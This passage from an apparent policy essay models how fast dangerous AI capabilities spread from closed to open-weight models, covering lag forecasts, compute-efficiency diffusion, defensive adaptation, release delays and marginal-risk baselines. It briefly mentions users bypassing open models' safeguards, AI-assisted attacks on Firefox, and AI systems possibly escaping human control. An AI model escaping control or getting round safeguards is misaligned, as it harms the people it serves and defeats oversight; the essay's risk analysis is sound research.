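A measured lag is much more informative, because researchers record long waits as well as short ones. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance that the typical lag is six months and an 80% chance that it is 18, and expects individual lags to differ from the typical one by a factor of about 1.6 either way. A single measured lag of six months is about 11 times as likely if the typical lag is six months, so it should raise the 20% to about 74%. Further measurements would add less, because they involve the same few companies and often the same models. Researchers also choose which benchmarks to include, but they usually publish that choice, so others can check it.

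The famous cases are still useful because one success proves that a task was within reach of somebody with those resources, and if that person publishes the tool, nobody else has to repeat the feat. Face-swapped pornography spread this way. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses cases sensibly. It draws on past incidents to make its scenarios realistic, but bases its probabilities mainly on historical frequencies and other statistics. It first estimates these probabilities as if language models did not exist. Experts in each field then review the scenarios. To test this process, the researchers sent a cybersecurity reviewer 12 estimates, three of which they had falsified along with the supporting reasons. Forecasters could copy this check, which takes little effort.

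Better evidence about amateurs would come from settings where someone records every attempt, as the organisers of the demixing contests did. A forecaster could also list a hundred hobby projects at the start of a year and follow all of them, including those their makers abandon. The Google memo of 2023 shows the danger of looking only at the most talked-about projects.

### Building the forecast

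The full calculation adds one term to the *T* + *L* of the opening section:

date of wide availability = *T* + *L* + *S*

*T* is still the frontier date and *L* the lag. The new term, *S*, is the time a user then needs to obtain equipment and skill. The forecaster has to define the level precisely enough to test whether a model has reached it. For example, "can hack a company" is too vague, so a forecaster could use "completes AISI's 32-step network attack in at least half of its attempts", although that attack is only a simulation.

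In a hypothetical example, a closed model reaches some dangerous level on 1 January 2027, and two forecasters disagree about how long outsiders will take to match it. The slow forecaster gives a lot of weight to GPT-3, which outsiders took about two years or more to match, and expects a median lag of 18 months. The fast forecaster relies on recent measurements, such as the six to seven months that Barry found for hacking, and expects a median lag of six months.

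Both assume that the lag follows a *log-normal* distribution, which means that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This suits waiting times because they can't be negative and are occasionally very long. If *m* is the median and *σ* is the spread of the logarithm, the chance that an open-weight model arrives within *t* months is

*Φ*( ln(*t* / *m*) / *σ* )

where *Φ* is again the share of a bell curve that falls below a given point. The slow forecaster uses a spread of 0.6, so the chance of an open model within a year is *Φ*(ln(12/18) / 0.6) = *Φ*(−0.68), or about 25%. With a spread of 0.4, the fast forecaster gets *Φ*(1.73), or about 96%.

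| | Slow forecaster | Fast forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Range that contains about two-thirds of lags | 10 to 33 months | 4 to 9 months |
| Chance of an open model within 4 months | under 1% | 16% |
| Chance of an open model within 12 months | 25% | 96% |

For a digital harm that needs little equipment or skill, *S* is close to zero, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the choice of lag. The slow forecaster would tell a bank that it probably has until 2028 to prepare. The fast forecaster would tell it that it probably has until July 2027, with about a one-in-six chance that it has only until the end of April.

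A forecaster who is unsure which view is right can average their forecasts, weighted by how likely each view seems. With 85% on the fast view and 15% on the slow one, the chance of an open model within a year is about 85%. If eight months pass without one, the probability of the slow view rises from 15% to about 41%, because a wait that long had only a 24% chance under the fast view. Forecasters should therefore revise the estimate as time passes, even if no open model appears.

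#### Adding a physical step

Now suppose that the harm also requires a laboratory and manual skill, which take a median of three years to acquire, with a spread of 0.5. The three years are only an assumption, but biology may work like this if tacit knowledge is as hard to gain as some experts think. If the person starts after the open model appears, the chance of being ready within a year of *T* is well under 1% for both forecasters. The median total wait is about 57 months for the slow forecaster and 43 for the fast one, so a threefold difference in the lag lengthens the total by only about a third. The chances of being ready within five years are about 54% and 78%, respectively.

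People can also train and buy equipment before the model exists. If they do, the date depends on the longer of *L* and *S* instead of their sum. The chances of being ready within five years are then about 83% and 85%, so the disagreement about the lag hardly affects the forecast.

In this example, research into how long beginners take to learn laboratory work would improve the forecast more than another measurement of the lag. But for a trained biologist, *S* might be a few weeks, and the lag would matter more. Forecasters therefore need a separate calculation for each kind of user.

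The estimate of *T* can be the largest source of error. In the 2025 biorisk survey, most experts' estimates of when models would match virologists were off by about five years or more, much more than any plausible disagreement about the lag of open models. The famous amateur cases don't help estimate *T*, because amateurs rarely reach a new level of capability first.

### Why a dangerous ability can spread while the leaders stay ahead

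A capability can reach almost everyone without costing the leading companies their advantage. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with a simple model. The performance that a developer gets for its money depends on how many operations a dollar buys and on how much performance each operation produces. Better chips improve the former, and better methods improve the latter. In symbols,

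*p* = *f*ₐ( *f*ₕ(*i*) )

where *i* is the money spent on computing, *f*ₕ converts money into operations, and *f*ₐ converts operations into performance *p*. Both functions improve over time, with two results. Pilz and colleagues call the falling cost of any fixed level of performance the *access effect*. In one of their examples, the cost of training a program to classify 93% of a standard set of images correctly fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a developer who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model each year.

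In one illustration, a large company, a smaller company and an individual each spend a constant amount on computing. As efficiency improves, the large company reaches a given capability first, followed by the smaller company and eventually the individual. By then the large company has moved well beyond it.

Suppose two chess players both improve by 100 rating points a year, and one starts 100 points ahead. The weaker player reaches every fixed standard exactly one year after the stronger one, but still loses about 64% of their games. Similarly, a harm that depends on an absolute level of capability, such as being able to produce a convincing fake photograph of a classmate, is delayed only by the length of the lag. But an advantage that depends on being ahead, as in financial trading or a lawsuit, can last as long as the leader keeps improving.

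A hacker needs only a fixed level of ability to break into a hospital that has not updated its software, but must compete with the defender when attacking a bank that uses a better model to watch its network. Pilz and colleagues therefore suggest that leading companies could use their stronger models, and their ability to run many more copies, to protect others. They doubt that this would work everywhere. In biology, a developer with an excellent model for predicting protein shapes might not find a cure for a toxin designed with a slightly worse one.

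They also describe *performance ceilings*. When a task is nearly solved, the leader can't improve much and followers catch up. For example, software could identify handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so even a much larger budget would now improve accuracy very little. This probably explains some of the amateur successes in audio. Once several programs separate a voice from a song well enough that professionals can barely rank them, a company's technical lead has little value. A forecaster should ask whether a dangerous task has a similar point at which more ability no longer helps.

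#### How long would amateurs need on their own?

The model also shows why it matters so much how a capability spreads. Pilz and colleagues cite estimates that the computing a dollar buys doubles about every two years, and that the computing needed for image classification halved every nine months. Together, these trends would cut the cost of training a model to a given level of performance about 3.6-fold a year. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train. At that rate, a person with $10,000 could train an equally good model after about seven years. The wait would be a little over four years if the computing needed instead fell sixfold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated for language models. These calculations ignore the skill required, which would lengthen the wait, and distillation, which would shorten it.

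The measured lag of several months therefore depends on companies publishing their models. Without such releases, an individual working alone would probably wait years.

Pilz and colleagues acknowledge that their basic model is too simple. Two of its simplifications make the leaders' advantage look smaller than it is. The model holds spending constant, but AI companies' spending on computing rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, and most of the growth came from the largest companies. It also assumes that everyone learns about better methods at the same time, although OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in 2019 and said almost nothing about GPT-4's in 2023.

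A further exception, which matters more for safety, is that some dangerous abilities could appear in small, specialised models. Large companies will probably discover most dangerous abilities first, because those abilities tend to need the most computing. But according to Pilz and colleagues, training DeepMind's specialised protein model, AlphaFold, took about a thousandth of the computing used for GPT-3. If a small group reached a dangerous level first, defenders might get no warning from the large laboratories, and the interval between *T* and public release might be close to zero.

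### Using the time for defence

Toner opposes the view that governments should restrict access to powerful models for as long as possible, which some people hold because the cost of reaching any fixed level of capability keeps falling. Toner was replying to Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed tracking advanced chips, guarding model weights against theft and building safeguards into models to keep dangerous abilities away from terrorists.

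Toner distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed level of capability. Chip controls can work at the frontier, because training a leading model may take hundreds of thousands of chips, but they can't stop someone with a few chips in a basement from using a capability that is several years old. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, and the controls would become more intrusive as they became less effective.

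The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* adds that nuclear controls took an international inspection agency, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military force, even though the weapons depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that made the rules at least partly enforceable. Software that anyone can copy has no such bottleneck. This comparison is persuasive for models already published but weaker for training, since anyone who wants to build a leading model needs chips, which are a physical bottleneck.

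Toner would use the adaptation buffer to prepare. For hacking, she suggests helping the operators of power grids and similar systems improve their security, putting the best models' abilities into defensive software before attackers can get them, and planning how an economy would recover from a major attack. For biology, her suggestions include screening DNA orders, monitoring disease, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She presents these as a sketch because she is not an expert in either field. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) make a similar case in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*. They argue that controlling which systems exist becomes harder as more developers enter the field, and that such controls also block beneficial uses. They want societies to reduce the harm from any given amount of spread.

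#### Is the buffer long enough?

Planners can use the forecast to decide when to start work. Suppose a programme to update hospital software takes 18 months, the fast forecaster is right, and *S* is close to zero. A planner who wants about a five-in-six chance of finishing before an open model arrives has to assume that open models lag closed ones by four months. The work must then start 14 months before closed models reach the dangerous level, when the evidence that they will reach it is still incomplete.

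Bengio and colleagues describe a similar problem as an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may be stuck with measures that don't work, while those that wait for proof may leave people unprotected. The dilemma is less severe for measures such as faster software updates and better disease monitoring, which would be worth having even if the forecast turned out to be wrong. Restrictions on research or publication are harder to justify on weak evidence, because most of their value depends on the forecast being right.

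Toner accepts that adaptation may fail. Several threats could arrive together, the necessary changes could be too slow, or somebody could find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Humanity has long experience of adapting to dangerous tools but has never had to adapt to systems more capable than itself, so she is less confident the approach would work if AI systems escaped human control.

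Fasano and colleagues describe a five-month head start when only selected defenders had Mythos Preview. This head start was a real test of the buffer. But after defenders find flaws, developers must fix them and users must install the fixes. Ament and colleagues attacked Firefox between those two steps, so a large number of fixes also gives attackers many new clues. The head start still helped, but a count of discovered flaws overstates how much safer people became.

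### Do release decisions still matter?

Delaying a model's publication has value even if its abilities will eventually spread anyway. Suppose, for illustration, that publishing a model would raise the annual chance of an epidemic that kills 100,000 people by a tenth of a percentage point. Waiting six months would then prevent an expected 50 deaths, even if the danger afterwards was the same. The delay would prevent more deaths if governments used the time well.

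The other main argument for caution is that publication can't be reversed. Zhang says this is why every check before release matters more for an open-weight model. Pilz and colleagues recommend giving the weights of advanced models only to responsible researchers, who could still examine them. Z.ai restricted GLM-5.3 to selected partners for two weeks, which shows that intermediate steps are possible, though that is a short time to use them.

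Critics of restriction make two good points. First, withholding a model delays access only until the next comparable open release, which may be a few days or several months away. Second, delay gives up the benefits of open models. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* weighs these benefits for models that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its author worries most about AI systems taking control from humans, and thinks open models at this level reduce that risk because outside researchers can retrain them, study their internal workings and test them without safety filters, and because the public becomes more aware of what AI can do. The author acknowledges that open models may also speed up general AI progress, which would probably be harmful overall, and supports measures to reduce the danger of misuse.

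This is a reasonable argument, but researchers don't need everyone else to have the weights. Giving access only to qualified researchers would provide much of the same knowledge, though less public awareness. It would also let the developer or a government decide who counts as qualified, which critics of closed models have reason to dislike.

#### When would the alarm be wrong?

Nathan Lambert, who had pointed to the lack of known attacks using GLM-5.3, went further in the autumn of 2026 and concluded from it that the world would have been "more or less fine" if someone had accidentally released Mythos Preview's weights in April. He expected more attacks, but thought this would speed up an existing trend rather than cause a sudden change.

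Within weeks, people were speaking of "Black October" because so many critical software flaws had come to light. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) mostly stood by his view but was nervous about it. He conceded that "fine" was a poor word for a period when the whole industry would have to make costly changes to how it handles software. He also noted that the damage had so far fallen mainly on companies that run large digital products, and that it had not shut down public infrastructure.

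Lambert insists that the warnings amount to a prediction that events can prove wrong, which is useful for forecasters. To score such a prediction, both sides need to define success in advance, because "disaster" and "fine" leave too much room for argument afterwards. A better question would be how many hospitals will have to cancel operations because of a cyberattack in 2027, compared with the average for the previous five years. The comparison with earlier years is essential. Lambert warns, for example, that thefts from cryptocurrency companies are poor evidence of new harm, because the industry has a very long history of them. Newly reported flaws are also ambiguous, because they may mean that defenders are finding problems before attackers do.

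### Counting only the added risk

A dangerous ability may already be available from other tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that the relevant quantity is *marginal risk*, the risk that an open model adds to what people could already do with closed models, web searches or older software. They set out six steps for estimating it, which they apply to digitally altered sexual images:

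1. Identify the threat and who would carry it out. Here it is individuals or online groups who make fake sexual images of people they know or of public figures.
2. Estimate the risk without open models. Photoshop had long made such images possible, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had already produced more than 100,000.
3. List the existing defences. Social media companies can remove the images, and a non-profit helps them to do so together.
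4. Look for evidence of added risk. Open models can learn to depict a specific person, and they are much easier for a beginner to use than Photoshop.
5. Ask how easily new defences could work. The models already run on ordinary laptops, so stopping their spread is not realistic, but sites can still remove versions made for this purpose.
6. State the uncertainties. People can move to anonymous or encrypted services that nobody moderates.

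Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the added risk from such images was considerable. They thought the added risk from automated discovery of software flaws was low, because attackers and defenders already had tools for this and defenders had better access to their own systems. They examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps.

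The best reason to use this method is that it keeps people from blaming a model for information anyone can find in a library. It also applies to closed models. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming these are safe, since their filters can fail, and a fair comparison has to count those failures.

A forecaster needs to cite Kapoor and colleagues' finding about software flaws with its date, because it assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. That was a fair judgement in February 2024, but the Firefox attacks show that it needed revisiting by October 2026. The attacks don't refute the method, since Kapoor and colleagues expected the risk to change as models improved. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) makes the same point about individual models: a comparison on release day can't settle how much harm will follow,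 because users may later fine-tune the model or bypass its safeguards. The framework proposes setting conditions in advance that would trigger a new comparison, and reserving the most intensive checks for open models that exceed the closed frontier.

#### The problem of a moving baseline

OpenAI used a version of this argument for gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues explain that OpenAI gave more weight than it had for earlier models to "differential harm", the change in harm compared with existing technology. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* objects that this comparison was a moving target, and that OpenAI made it under its own rules without outside oversight. Within weeks of the release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability without publishing comparable tests.

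The choice of baseline matters because small increases in risk compound. Suppose each new open model raises the risk of some disaster by 5% compared with the models already available. Every developer could truthfully say that its release adds little, but after 20 releases the risk would be about 2.7 times its starting level. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a "slippery slope" and argues that it is especially serious for open models, because nobody can withdraw the earlier ones. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares it to a frog in slowly heating water.

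Competition could make the problem worse. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, from the AI policy research centre GovAI, warns that a company may wrongly conclude that weakening its safeguards adds no risk because a rival has already weakened its own. Some harms, such as dangerous medical advice, grow with the number of users, so a second careless company adds to the damage. One company's decision could also lead many others to lower their standards at the same time. *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects on moral grounds that "everyone else is doing it" is rarely a good excuse for endangering people. Its author also argues that if all developers reason this way, they undermine the cooperation that could prevent the risk.

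Marginal risk is still useful, although these objections show that it is a poor measure of total danger. A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know how much risk that would add to the risk from models already available. Someone deciding how much to spend on vaccines or software security needs to know the total risk. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates the two comparisons. A *pre-AI* baseline leaves out modern AI systems, for example by assuming the technology of 2023, while a *post-AI* baseline includes the most dangerous models already available. The paper finds that developers' safety policies are inconsistent about which baseline they use.

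A forecaster can report both figures. In the example above, the twentieth release adds 5% on the post-AI baseline, and the twenty releases together add about 165% on the pre-AI one. The forecaster should also give absolute numbers, as *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends, because a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark deaths. If the original annual chance of the disaster was one in a million, an increase to 2.7 in a million may not justify a costly restriction. If it was 0.3%, the median estimate for a major human-caused epidemic in the 2025 survey, the same growth would raise it to about 0.8%, and governments should respond long before the twentieth release.
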